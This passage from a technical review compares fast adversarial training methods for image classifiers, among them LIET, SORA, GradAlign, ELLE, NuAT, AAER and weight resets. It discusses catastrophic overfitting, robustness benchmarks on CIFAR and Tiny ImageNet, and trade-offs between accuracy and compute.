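The ratio is 1 if only one value has a nonzero slope, and equals the number of values if all slopes have the same size. For the three slopes in the table, it is about 1.6 out of a possible 3. When the ratio is low, the l2 and l-infinity attacks point in very different directions, because FGSM makes most of its changes to values that hardly matter. Mehouachi and Jabari suggest that the collapse happens when such concentrated gradients are combined with an l-infinity budget, so their method lowers p when gradients are concentrated. They report robustness competitive with other single-step methods, without added noise or penalties.

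Their comparison of norms is weaker evidence that l2 training is inherently safer. FGSM training at 8/255 collapsed while l2 training at 32/255 stayed stable, but a full FGSM perturbation at 8/255 is about 14 times as long as that l2 budget allows. A fair test would compare perturbations of similar length. Training under an l2 budget can also collapse, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues showed by adding patterns to the images.

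### Starting from earlier perturbations

Random noise is unlikely to be a harmful perturbation, so some methods start the step from one that has already worked. Free training reuses the perturbation from the previous update. FGSM-PGI, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2022, starts from perturbations found earlier in training. FGSM-UAP starts from a universal perturbation, a single pattern that raises the loss on many images. This method takes about 50% more computation than FGSM with a random start.

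FGSM-PGI and FGSM-UAP do well at a perturbation budget of 8/255 but fail at 16/255. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, they averaged 49.73% and 49.36% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 47.97% for N-FGSM. At 16/255, they scored 0.11% and 0.03%, though both classified about 88% of unaltered images correctly. FGSM-PGI can also fail at 8/255. In a single run on CIFAR-100, a wide network trained with it at that budget scored only 1.54%.

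Predictable starting perturbations may contribute to catastrophic overfitting. If the attack on an image starts from a similar perturbation in every epoch, the network has more opportunity to adapt to it than to fresh noise. No one has tested this by varying only how predictable the start is.

How the experimenters selected the networks may also have made the failures look worse. For each run, they kept the weights that did best against PGD-10 on held-out images. At 16/255, the selected FGSM-PGI networks scored 19.02% under PGD-10 on test images but only 8.78% under PGD-50. If the experimenters had used a stronger attack for validation, they might have kept weights from before the collapse.

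### Removing label information

Label leaking shows that one-step perturbations can carry information about the correct label. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025) reports that after a collapse, some of this information transfers between images. The effect was clearest at 16/255 and varied greatly between runs. At 8/255, patterns computed on a plain grey image transferred barely better than patterns computed on random noise.

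The paper's method, LIET, tries to hide the label by changing the start:

1. For each class, compute an FGSM pattern on a plain grey image, using that class as the label. On CIFAR-10, repeat this every ten batches.
2. For each training image, add or subtract the pattern for its class, with equal probability.
3. Take an FGSM step from there and train on the result.

The random choice between adding and subtracting the pattern is meant to prevent the network from using it to predict the class. LIET also replaces a random part of each pattern with noise and adds a loss term that keeps the network's outputs similar on the original and altered images.

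LIET worked at budgets up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and up to 12/255 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. These are the CIFAR-10 results at 16/255, averaged over three runs with an 18-layer network:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 63.09% | 22.50% | 74 |
| LIET | 52.72% | 25.22% | 101 |
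| PGD-10, averaged weights | 71.10% | 25.09% | 358 |

LIET was as robust as the PGD-trained network in less than a third of the time, but misclassified far more unaltered images. Its advantage over N-FGSM nearly disappeared on Tiny ImageNet at 12/255, where LIET scored 11.29% under AutoAttack and N-FGSM scored 11.11%.

It is hard to know how much of LIET's success at 16/255 comes from removing label information, because above 8/255 the method also follows N-FGSM in leaving out the clipping and drawing its noise from up to twice the budget. It also uses averaged weights and softened labels, and either could improve robustness separately.

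### Adapting the step size

A fixed step can be too short for some images and too long for others. Kim and colleagues therefore try several fractions of the FGSM step and train on the perturbation that gives the lowest accuracy. Each trial needs another forward pass. De Jorge and colleagues found that the method still led to catastrophic overfitting in some settings.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* avoids the trials by using the size of earlier gradients. Its method, ATAS, gives shorter steps to images with large gradients, which lead to collapse more easily. For each image, it keeps a running average v of the squared gradient length and sets the step to

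$$\alpha=\frac{2c\varepsilon}{c+\sqrt v},\qquad c=0.01.$$

The step is ε when √v is 0.01 and ε/2 when √v is 0.03. ATAS has to store data for every training image. Teymourian and colleagues couldn't run it on Tiny ImageNet because their graphics card ran out of memory.

A large gradient doesn't necessarily mean that the loss bends sharply, so Teymourian and colleagues estimate the bend directly. In SORA, the method they published in 2026, the limit on the step size depends on how much the slope changes along the attack:

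1. Start from random noise between −ε and ε, and compute the input gradient g.
2. For each pixel value, draw a step size at random between zero and a limit α*, and move the value in the direction of its gradient's sign. Clip only to the valid brightness range.
3. Run the altered image forward and backward to update the weights, and keep the new input gradient g′ from the same backward pass.
4. Use g and g′ to set α* for the next batch.

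The calculation treats the loss along the attack direction as a parabola. The ratio

$$r=\frac{\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,g'_i}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

compares the slope at the end of the step with the slope at the start. If r is below 1, the slope has fallen, and for a step of size α the parabola peaks at

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-r}.$$

For the curve L(t) = 0.1 + 8t(1 − t), the slope is 8 at the start and −8 after a full FGSM step, so r is −1. The formula gives half a step, which is where the loss is highest. If the slope doesn't fall, the loss has no peak ahead and SORA uses the largest step it allows.

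In practice, SORA averages r over recent batches, replaces α in the numerator with a constant of 0.02 (about 5 brightness levels), and caps α* at 2ε. At ε = 8/255, α* drops below this cap only when r is below about 0.68. The weight update already needs a backward pass, so extending it to the input adds almost no computation. The estimate is always one batch out of date, but the weights change little between batches.

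The cosine between the same two gradients, which Teymourian and colleagues call PertAlign, also gives a warning of catastrophic overfitting without requiring extra gradient computations. In one FGSM run, it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. Each cell gives accuracy under PGD-10, followed by accuracy on unaltered images:

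| Training | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 61.5%, 90.6% | 41.9%, 87.3% | 12.1%, 86.9% | 8.9%, 83.9% |
| N-FGSM | 66.4%, 87.4% | 48.7%, 79.1% | 37.5%, 69.4% | 29.2%, 61.2% |
| SORA | 66.9%, 87.9% | 48.6%, 79.9% | 37.3%, 72.2% | 27.1%, 67.7% |

ATAS is stable up to 8/255, but at that size it is already less robust than the other methods, and its steps may be too short. At 12/255, its robust accuracy has a standard deviation of almost 10 points. N-FGSM and SORA are about equally robust up to 12/255. At 16/255, SORA's robust accuracy is 2 points lower than N-FGSM's, but its accuracy on unaltered images is more than 6 points higher.

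These results provide little evidence about SORA's adaptive rule. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, α* stayed at its maximum for nearly the whole run, so SORA was in effect training with random step sizes between zero and 2ε. In that case, like N-FGSM, it relies on varied perturbations that can go well beyond the budget.

The adaptive rule matters much more on PathMNIST, where SORA scored 45.56% under PGD-10 with the rule and 17.23% without it. When Teymourian and colleagues removed the random sampling of step sizes, the score barely changed, at 45.35%. This result fits poorly with their view that varied step sizes are central to preventing the collapse, at least on this dataset.

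Under AutoAttack, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy on PathMNIST, far above N-FGSM's 1.90% but below the 40.84% of PGD-2 training. Part of SORA's lead over N-FGSM may come from tuning, because Teymourian and colleagues used this dataset to choose two of SORA's settings. Raising one of them, the constant, from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered accuracy under PGD-10 to 19.90%. However, N-FGSM did not match SORA in the settings they tried for it.

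A fairer test is TissueMNIST, a collection of kidney cell images used with no further tuning. At a perturbation size of 3/255, plain FGSM and FGSM with a random start both collapsed there on an 18-layer network. The simpler N-FGSM scored slightly higher than SORA under AutoAttack, at 48.15% compared with 47.06%.

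## Fixes that change the loss or the weights

FGSM finds the most harmful perturbation when the loss is linear within the perturbation budget. Developers can train the network so that its loss is closer to linear, instead of adapting the step to the loss's curvature. They usually do this by adding a penalty to the training loss, multiplied by a weight λ.

If a penalty is computed from gradients or from FGSM's output, training may lower it by masking the network's gradients without making the network robust. Each of these methods therefore needs testing with stronger attacks, including some that use no gradients.

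### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned gradient alignment, their measure of local linearity, into a penalty called GradAlign:

$$\Omega=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\right],$$

where each entry of η is uniform between −ε and ε. With the λ of 0.2 that they use at 8/255, the fall in alignment from 0.95 to 0.05 in the collapse described earlier would add 0.18 to the training loss.

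If the gradient keeps its direction throughout the budget, most of its signs stay the same too. A step computed at the original image then keeps raising the loss until it reaches the edge of the budget.

Training with GradAlign takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone because it needs double backpropagation. The penalty contains gradients with respect to the input, and training has to differentiate these again with respect to the weights. Lin and colleagues measured 36.1 seconds per epoch with GradAlign, 11.0 with FGSM and 16.4 with PGD-2.

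These are the average accuracies under 50-step PGD, without early stopping:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM + GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% | 42.08% | 24.04% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% | 47.28% | 14.30% |
| PGD-2 + GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% | 47.02% | 31.26% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% | 52.08% | 38.32% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse in all these settings and even at 32/255, where the network classified only 23% of unaltered images correctly. It helps PGD-2 training only in settings where PGD-2 collapses without it. At 8/255, PGD-2 without GradAlign is faster and slightly more robust than FGSM with GradAlign.

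The choice of λ matters, but not very much. At 16/255, any value from 0.25 to 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy, while some runs collapsed at smaller values. Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose λ using test images, which may have improved their scores slightly.

The remaining gap to PGD-10 could mean that the penalty constrains the network too much. Sivashankar and Selvam found that a small network could be robust without high local linearity.

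Andriushchenko and Flammarion also combined FGSM with two older penalties: the squared length of the input gradient, and CURE, which is the squared distance between the gradients at the original image and at the FGSM image. Both prevented the collapse at 8/255. At 16/255, CURE reached 25.38% and the length penalty 13.64%, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

A network can lower the penalty on gradient length by shrinking its gradients, which is one way to mask them. GradAlign doesn't encourage this because it uses the cosine between gradients, which doesn't change when they shrink.

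GradAlign has a different weakness. In an image with 3,072 values, a random shift is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, so it typically moves the image only about 1% as far along the FGSM direction as a full FGSM step does. If the loss bent only along that direction, the penalty would barely increase. In all of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, however, gradient alignment was very highly correlated with the cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations.

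They checked for gradient masking with AutoAttack. At 8/255, it lowered robust accuracy from 47.58% to 44.54% for GradAlign networks and from 45.10% to 42.80% for networks trained with a random start. At 16/255, the GradAlign score fell by more, from 28.88% to 20.56%. Lin and colleagues saw a 7-point drop at that budget even for PGD-10 training, so the larger drop isn't suspicious in itself.

### ELLE

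Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoid double backpropagation by measuring the loss itself instead of its gradients. Their method, ELLE, adds these steps to plain FGSM training:

1. Draw two random points, a and b, within the budget around the image.
2. Draw a random fraction α between 0 and 1, and find the point c = (1 − α)a + αb on the line between them.
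3. Compute the penalty

$$E=\big(L(c)-(1-\alpha)L(a)-\alpha L(b)\big)^2.$$

4. Update the weights on the FGSM image, with λE added to the loss.

If the loss is linear between a and b, the loss at c is the weighted average of the losses at a and b, so the penalty is zero. For the earlier curve L(t) = 0.1 + 8t(1 − t), with a at t = 0, b at t = 1 and α = 0.5, the loss is 0.1 at both ends and 2.1 in the middle. The gap is therefore 2 and the penalty is 4.

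Abad Rocamora and colleagues show that for a smooth loss, the gap is approximately

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\times(\text{second derivative of the loss from } a \text{ to } b).$$

Lowering ELLE's penalty lowers curvature, which is the main source of error in FGSM's straight-line prediction. ELLE computes the loss at three extra points but needs only ordinary backpropagation. Training with ELLE took less than half as long as training with GradAlign, CURE or a third penalty that searches for the point where the loss departs most from linearity.

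An adaptive version, ELLE-A, starts with λ at zero. It raises λ to its maximum whenever the penalty is more than two standard deviations above its average so far, and otherwise lets λ decay. The method adapts λ because a constant penalty seems unnecessary early in training. Plain FGSM training did not overfit catastrophically in its first 15 epochs, even though its linearity error was ten times that of ELLE.

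On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, the scores under AutoAttack were:

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM + GradAlign | 44.66% | 17.46% |
| ELLE | 42.78% | 18.28% |
| ELLE-A | 44.32% | 18.03% |
| PGD-10 | 46.95% | 24.77% |

Like GradAlign, ELLE samples random points, so it is a weak test of whether the loss bends along any single direction. If the loss followed the curve above along the FGSM direction and were straight in every other direction, two random points would give an average gap of about 0.0004 instead of 2. This helps explain why λ has to be so large (5,000 in one experiment). In real collapses, the measured penalty rises sharply when robustness is lost, so the bending isn't confined to one direction.

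Masking may satisfy ELLE more easily than GradAlign. If the loss is close to zero at nearly all random points, ELLE's penalty is too, even when adversarial examples exist nearby. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested for false robustness with AutoAttack and found no collapse. But in Pan and Yao's later benchmark, the average and spread of ELLE's three AutoAttack scores are consistent with two networks scoring about 47% and one about 3%, a failure that 50-step PGD mostly missed.

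*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) derives another penalty from the error of the linear approximation and combines it with a scaled attack step.

### NuAT and matching outputs

Another kind of penalty penalizes the network for giving different outputs for an image and its adversarial version. If the outputs barely change within the budget, the loss can't depart far from linear there. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe such penalties as pushing the network towards a locally constant function, which is a special case of a locally linear one.

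This works only while FGSM is effective, because otherwise the two outputs are similar and the penalty is small. Lin and colleagues saw this failure with adversarial logit pairing, which penalises the squared difference between the two sets of outputs. Added to FGSM with a random start, it gave 46.59% robust accuracy at 8/255 but 0.02% at 12/255. TRADES, which compares the predicted probabilities, also failed at 12/255 when they used it with a one-step attack.

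Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training*, use the penalty in the attack as well as in training. Their method is called NuAT, for nuclear-norm adversarial training, and its training loss is

$$L\big(f(X),Y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|f(\tilde X)-f(X)\big\|_* .$$

X is a batch of images, X̃ contains their adversarial versions, and Y contains their labels. For each image, f gives one score per class, before the network converts the scores to probabilities. The difference f(X̃) − f(X) is a matrix with one row per image and one column per class. Its nuclear norm is the sum of its singular values.

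For each batch, NuAT works like this:

1. Add or subtract a fixed amount of noise from every pixel value, choosing the sign at random.
2. Take one FGSM step of size ε and clip the total change to the budget. In every other batch, the step also tries to raise the nuclear norm.
3. Update the weights with the loss above, which applies the labels only to the unaltered images.

The nuclear norm depends on the directions of the changes as well as their sizes. Suppose there are two images and two classes. If the attack changes both images' scores by (3, −3), the norm is 6. If it changes one by (3, −3) and the other by (3, 3), the changes are just as large but the norm is about 8.5. The penalty is therefore smaller for changes that follow a common pattern than for equally large changes that differ between images. Sriramanan and colleagues argue that this smooths the network only where necessary,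 while an ordinary squared difference restricts it equally in every direction. The example contradicts Pan's description of the penalty as discouraging changes concentrated in a few directions, since the concentrated changes have the smaller norm.

NuAT needs no double backpropagation, but each update takes at least three forward passes because the unaltered images must also go through the network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an 18-layer network trained with NuAT reached 49.24% accuracy under AutoAttack, or 50.75% with averaged weights. PGD training without averaging reached 48.75%. On ImageNet at 4/255, NuAT with averaged weights reached 35.42% under a strong 100-step attack, compared with 27.44% for FGSM with a random start.

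Long runs and wide networks can still make NuAT unstable. Sriramanan and colleagues therefore watch for a sudden drop in the training loss on unaltered images, a typical sign of collapse, and switch to a two-step attack when it occurs. On a wide 34-layer network, this took the equivalent of five extra epochs and raised the AutoAttack score from 50.81% to 51.58%.

The method also fails at larger budgets. In tests by de Jorge and colleagues, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 71% at 10/255 to 80% at 16/255, although a larger budget should have lowered it. The matching accuracy under PGD, reprinted by Lin and colleagues, fell from 50.10% at 8/255 to 17.54% at 12/255 and 3.29% at 16/255. When de Jorge and colleagues added the nuclear penalty to N-FGSM, which uses stronger noise, training didn't collapse.

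The default λ of 4 suits data with about ten classes. Teymourian and colleagues found that training collapsed on datasets with more classes, so they lowered λ to 1.

Sriramanan and colleagues knew that the network could lower its loss by making the attack weak. To check for this, they plotted the loss around images and ran targeted attacks, attacks without gradients and attacks designed against the nuclear penalty. Their main results are also evidence against gradient masking at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, since replacing 20-step PGD with AutoAttack lowered accuracy by about as much for NuAT (4.1 points) as for PGD training (4.3). These checks don't apply to the budgets and datasets where NuAT collapses.

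### AAER

Lin and colleagues look directly for failed attacks, calling a training example abnormal if the FGSM step lowers its loss instead of raising it. A few abnormal examples exist even in healthy training. In a run with random starts at 16/255, their number rose 19-fold in the epoch of the collapse and 66-fold by the next. Within the epoch of the collapse, accuracy under PGD fell from its peak to nearly zero in 18 updates, while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70.

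Leaving these examples out of training delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Lin and colleagues concluded that the network needs an incentive to stop producing them, and added the penalty AAER (abnormal adversarial examples regularization):

$$R=\lambda_1\,\frac{n}{m}\,\Big(\lambda_2 A+\lambda_3\max(B_{\text{abn}}-B_{\text{norm}},\,0)\Big).$$

Here n of the m examples in the batch are abnormal, meaning that their loss falls, and A is the average fall. B is the average squared change in the class scores during the attack, computed separately for abnormal and normal examples. The penalty applies only if the scores of abnormal examples change more than those of normal ones, or if the loss of abnormal examples falls, and the second condition is true by definition.

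At 16/255, Lin and colleagues set the three weights to 1, 7 and 3.25. If the loss on abnormal examples falls by 0.5 on average and the two B values differ by 1, the penalty is about 0.42 when 8 of 128 examples are abnormal and about 3.4 when 64 are. The penalty is therefore close to zero in healthy training and grows quickly as a collapse begins.

AAER reuses outputs from the attack and the update, so it adds hardly any computation. An epoch took 11.2 seconds instead of 11.0. These are the CIFAR-10 results under 50-step PGD, averaged over three runs:

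| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Plain FGSM + AAER | 46.66% | 24.12% | 12.19% |
| N-FGSM | 47.91% | 27.14% | 8.30% |
| N-FGSM + AAER | 48.31% | 28.20% | 12.97% |

It is impressive that plain FGSM avoids catastrophic overfitting without any change to the attack. However, the resulting network classified only 52% of unaltered images correctly at 16/255, compared with 62% for N-FGSM with AAER.

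Most of the penalty's effect comes from its class-score term. With random starts at 16/255, penalizing the number of abnormal examples, their fall in loss, or both ended at 0.00% robust accuracy. The count can't help alone because it is a whole number and so provides no gradient. Multiplying it by the class-score term gave 23.29%, close to the full penalty's 23.87%.

AAER takes little compute but needs careful tuning. Lin and colleagues chose different weights for each perturbation budget, dataset and starting method. At a budget of 16/255, lowering the third weight from 3.25 to 2.25 brought the collapse back.

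The penalty rules out networks on which FGSM lowers the loss, but it is also zero if FGSM raises the loss on every image by a tiny amount, so a network could in principle satisfy it by keeping the attack weak. Lin and colleagues tested for this with AutoAttack. N-FGSM with AAER scored 44.79% at 8/255 and 20.18% at 16/255, compared with 46.95% and 22.29% for PGD-10 training, so there is no sign of large-scale masking.

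### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's method lets the collapse begin and then undoes it. It relies on the finding that the running average of the weights can stay robust for a while after the current weights have collapsed. The procedure, which Pan calls a guard, is:

1. After every update, set the average to 0.9995 times its old value plus 0.0005 times the current weights.
2. After every epoch, measure the current weights' accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images.
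3. Compare the result with the best one so far. If it is more than 8 points lower, replace the current weights with the average and continue training.
4. Wait at least three epochs before another reset, and allow no more than five in a run.
5. At the end, keep the weights that did best under PGD-10 on the validation images.

Pan built the guard on a method that combines NuAT's nuclear norm with a penalty on the squared difference between each image's clean and adversarial scores. Each update takes three forward passes, and a run lasts 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the fastest strong methods and about 2 hours for PGD training.

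Without the guard, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. With it, none did, and the average under AutoAttack was 50.45%. The individual runs at 8/255 show how much of this came from resets:

| Random seed | AutoAttack without guard | AutoAttack with guard | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Survived | 50.19% | 0 |
| 1 | 7.57% | 50.40% | 0 |
| 2 | 7.48% | 50.61% | 3 or 4 |
| 3 | Survived | 50.60% | 0 |

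(Pan reports both three and four resets for seed 2. The two surviving networks averaged 50.67%.)

The guard rescued only one of these runs. With seed 1, it never triggered, so the second run must have survived for another reason, probably a difference in random numbers. The guard would probably have missed the original failure, because that network still looked robust on the validation images.

Four runs are also too few to show that the method is reliable. Pan points out that four successes in a row are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

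The guard never triggered in the main runs on CIFAR-100 either, so the 27.15% score came from the underlying method. That score depended on cutting the maximum weight of the nuclear norm from 4 to 1.25. A single run with the maximum at 4 scored 11.20%.

A set of controls on one seed gives better evidence for the reset itself. A reset at a fixed epoch just before the collapse, with no measurement to trigger it, gave 49.99%. Keeping the collapsed weights and changing only the loss gave 7.05%. The reset also has to happen early enough. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, the guard acted one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%. A threshold of 5 made little difference, while 3 caused unnecessary resets.

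Pan also tried pulling the weights gently towards the average throughout training, and one of five runs failed. A stronger pull ruined training because it also undid useful learning.

The guard adds no penalty of its own, but the underlying method could mask gradients in the same way as NuAT. Pan warns that comparing adversarial outputs with those at the attack's noisy starting point, instead of those for the unaltered image, rewards the network for flattening the direction that the attack uses. Pan's own results don't support this, since the one run listed with that setup scored 49.85%.

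The finished networks show little sign of masking. The parts of AutoAttack that go beyond its two PGD variants lowered accuracy by at most 0.02 points. Pan also ranked images by how well they resisted AutoAttack across networks. The ranking for the guarded networks was similar to that for other healthy ones (rank correlation 0.85), whereas the correlation for a collapsed network was only 0.39.

Although training uses a one-step attack, the guard depends on a multi-step measurement. Pan doesn't count this as extra computation because the benchmark already runs PGD-10 after every epoch to choose which weights to keep. In a training setup without that evaluation, the guard increases computation by up to a tenth. The guard also won't trigger a reset if a network wrongly appears robust to PGD-10 on the validation images.

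On plain FGSM training, the guard has no safe weights to restore, because the average drifts along with the current weights. With no limit on resets, it reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs, each time to an average that was losing robustness. With the usual limits, the run ended at 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, about what plain FGSM training reaches when developers just keep the best averaged weights.

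## Choosing a method by robustness, stability and cost

Published scores for these methods are hard to compare because researchers use different training schedules and extra techniques. For N-FGSM on an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Teymourian and colleagues measured 43.96% accuracy under AutoAttack. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, obtained 44.54%, and Pan and Yao obtained 47.77%. Several competing methods differ from one another by less than this 3.81-point gap.

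### How the benchmark works

In the FastAT Benchmark, published in April 2026, Pan and Yao rewrote more than twenty methods in a single codebase. They ran each one with a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, using three random seeds per dataset. Every run used an 18-layer network, 100 epochs and batches of 128 images, with no extra or synthetic data.

All the one-step methods also use averaged weights and strong label smoothing. These two techniques are most likely the reason for N-FGSM's higher score, since Zhao and colleagues trained for 110 epochs and still got 44.54%. After every epoch, the code runs PGD-10 on held-out images and keeps the network with the best result for the final tests.

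Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, one of the leading methods, so they are not neutral, but they have released their code and settings so that others can check the results.

The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack, with the standard deviation over three runs, and training time in seconds. FGSM-RS-CS is a version of FGSM with a random start, designed to converge more smoothly.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Seconds | Tiny ImageNet | Seconds |
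|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% ± 0.38 | 1,824 | 18.74% ± 0.11 | 10,000 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 | 18.79% ± 0.08 | 8,163 |
| LIET | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 | 19.88% ± 0.09 | 11,463 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% ± 0.08 | 2,647 | 19.55% ± 0.11 | 11,200 |
| NuAT | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 | 10.20% ± 0.44 | 15,309 |
| ELLE | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 2,943 | 18.81% ± 0.21 | 19,270 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 | 17.87% ± 0.19 | 35,944 |
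| PGD | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 | 17.04% ± 0.08 | 28,575 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 | 19.77% ± 0.16 | 28,573 |

### What the results show

Averaging the weights adds about 6 points to the robust accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 and only about 1% to the training time. Few of the one-step fixes make as much difference. The fair comparison for a one-step method is PGD with averaging, because the one-step networks use averaging too. NuAT, LIET and FGSM-PGI beat plain PGD training by more than 5 points on CIFAR-10, but none beats PGD with averaging.

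LIET is half a point behind averaged PGD and takes 37% as long. On Tiny ImageNet, it is 0.11 points ahead, which is less than the spread between runs, and takes 40% as long.

GradAlign is hard to justify at this budget. On Tiny ImageNet it takes 26% longer than PGD training and is almost 2 points less robust than PGD with averaging. GradAlign is slower even though it uses fewer passes per batch. Teymourian and colleagues list three forward and two backward passes for GradAlign, compared with eleven of each for PGD-10, but one of GradAlign's backward passes is a double backpropagation, which is much slower.

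NuAT has the highest average of any one-step method on CIFAR-10, although its lead over LIET is too small to be meaningful. On Tiny ImageNet, its average is the second lowest, above only N-FGSM with AAER, which averages 8.74% ± 11.65 in the benchmark results that Pan lists. NuAT correctly classifies only 26.63% of unaltered Tiny ImageNet images. Either the penalty is too strong for this dataset, or training collapsed and the code kept a network from an early epoch. Lowering the penalty's weight may not be enough. With the lower weight that Teymourian and colleagues chose for datasets with many classes, NuAT reached 22.13% on CIFAR-100 but only 10.32% on Tiny ImageNet.

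Pan and Yao write that the ranking of methods is broadly the same on all three datasets, but NuAT and GAT are both large exceptions. GAT, an earlier method from the same group as NuAT, falls from 49.15% on CIFAR-10 to 11.33% on Tiny ImageNet, where even plain FGSM training scores 14.87%. A good result on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor reason to choose a method for a dataset with many more classes.

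### Collapses that the scores don't show

The benchmark scores the best network from each run, so a run can collapse and still get a respectable score. Pan later searched the benchmark's training logs for such cases. He counted a run as collapsed when accuracy under PGD-10 fell by more than 30 points in one epoch and stayed below 10% for the next three, while accuracy under FGSM stayed above 30%.

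By this definition, the weights being trained collapsed in at least 11 of the CIFAR-10 runs. The averaged weights collapsed in only 4 of those runs, and late enough that a robust network could be saved first. Averaging gave less protection on CIFAR-100, where the averaged weights collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could identify, between 1 and 29 epochs after the weights being trained.

Plain FGSM training probably reaches 37.28% because of this protection, since Teymourian and colleagues got 0.00% in all their runs with the same type of network. If the saved networks come from early in training, that would also explain why they classify only 69.17% of unaltered images correctly, the lowest figure in the CIFAR-10 results.

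A small spread does not guarantee stability. The standard deviation for plain FGSM is only 0.30 points because every run fails and the selection rule picks a checkpoint from a similar stage of each. FGSM with a random start has a much larger spread, 43.09% ± 5.33. Those figures would fit two stable runs at about 46% and a third that collapsed and had about 37% after selection, the same as plain FGSM.

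Developers will get the same protection if they copy the whole procedure, including averaging and selection, but may not if they copy only the training method. NuAT scored 50.10% in the benchmark but 18.60% ± 19.21 when Teymourian and colleagues trained it on an 18-layer network. N-FGSM scored only 4 points lower in their test than in the benchmark. The two tests differ in several ways, so averaging and selection may not explain the whole gap for NuAT.

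Reporting results for both the final network and the best one would reveal many of these failures. Zhao and colleagues report both. On Tiny ImageNet, FGSM-PGI's best network scored 17.00% under AutoAttack and its final network scored 14.86%.

### Where PGD overstates robustness

Accuracy under AutoAttack is 2 to 6 points lower than under PGD-50 for 19 of the 21 CIFAR-10 entries. The gap between the two accuracies is much larger for the other two entries.

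ELLE's gap of almost 15 points comes mainly from the one failed run mentioned earlier, which probably scored about 37% under PGD-50 and 3% under AutoAttack. A developer who saw only the PGD-50 score would mistake a network with almost no robustness for a mediocre one.

The other exception is SSAT, Kim and colleagues' method, which tries several fractions of the FGSM step. It scores 51.46% under PGD-50 but only 38.33% under AutoAttack. The spread under AutoAttack is just 1.55 points, so one unlucky run can't explain the gap. SSAT seems to produce networks on which PGD is a weak attack.

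Ranking methods by their accuracy under PGD can also put them in the wrong order. Zhao and colleagues propose a method called DDG, which trains on smaller perturbations for images the network is unsure about and changes the labels of images the network misclassifies. On CIFAR-10, DDG's accuracy was almost 5 points higher than FGSM-PGI's under PGD-50 (59.33%) but half a point lower under AutoAttack (48.08%).

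The Carlini–Wagner attack, whose loss compares the score of the correct class with that of the highest-scoring wrong class, lowered DDG's accuracy to 49.86%. Adding steps to PGD didn't reveal this weakness, since DDG scored 60.44% with 10 steps and 59.33% with 50. PGD results are therefore most doubtful for methods that alter the labels or the loss.

### Three choices

A developer who wants to use as little compute as possible can choose between FGSM-RS-CS and N-FGSM. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS-CS is the fastest method and scores 48.64%. Its two-minute lead over N-FGSM is weak evidence of a real difference in speed, because plain FGSM took longer than both despite doing no more work. On Tiny ImageNet, N-FGSM is faster and equally robust. N-FGSM is also simpler, but on CIFAR-100 it is 1.3 points less robust than FGSM-RS-CS.

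A little extra training time is worthwhile. On CIFAR-10, LIET takes 13 minutes longer than FGSM-RS-CS and scores 1.35 points higher, or about 10 minutes per point. Averaged PGD takes another 74 minutes and adds 0.5 points over LIET, or almost two and a half hours per point.

Averaged PGD is the most robust choice on CIFAR-10. It leads LIET by 0.26 points on CIFAR-100, and the two are equal on Tiny ImageNet. Pan's later method with weight resets does slightly better on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, after separate tuning for each.

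Accuracy on unaltered images may decide the choice of method. On CIFAR-100, LIET classifies 50.47% of these images correctly and averaged PGD 57.62%. FGSM-PGI is a good compromise because it reaches 56.61% on unaltered images, and its 26.29% accuracy under AutoAttack is only 0.35 points below LIET's. However, it needs 18.6 GB of graphics memory on Tiny ImageNet, four times as much as LIET.

The case for PGD is much stronger on unfamiliar data. On PathMNIST tissue images, Teymourian and colleagues measured 50.70% accuracy under AutoAttack for PGD-10 training, about 15 points higher than for SORA, the best one-step method on the same network.

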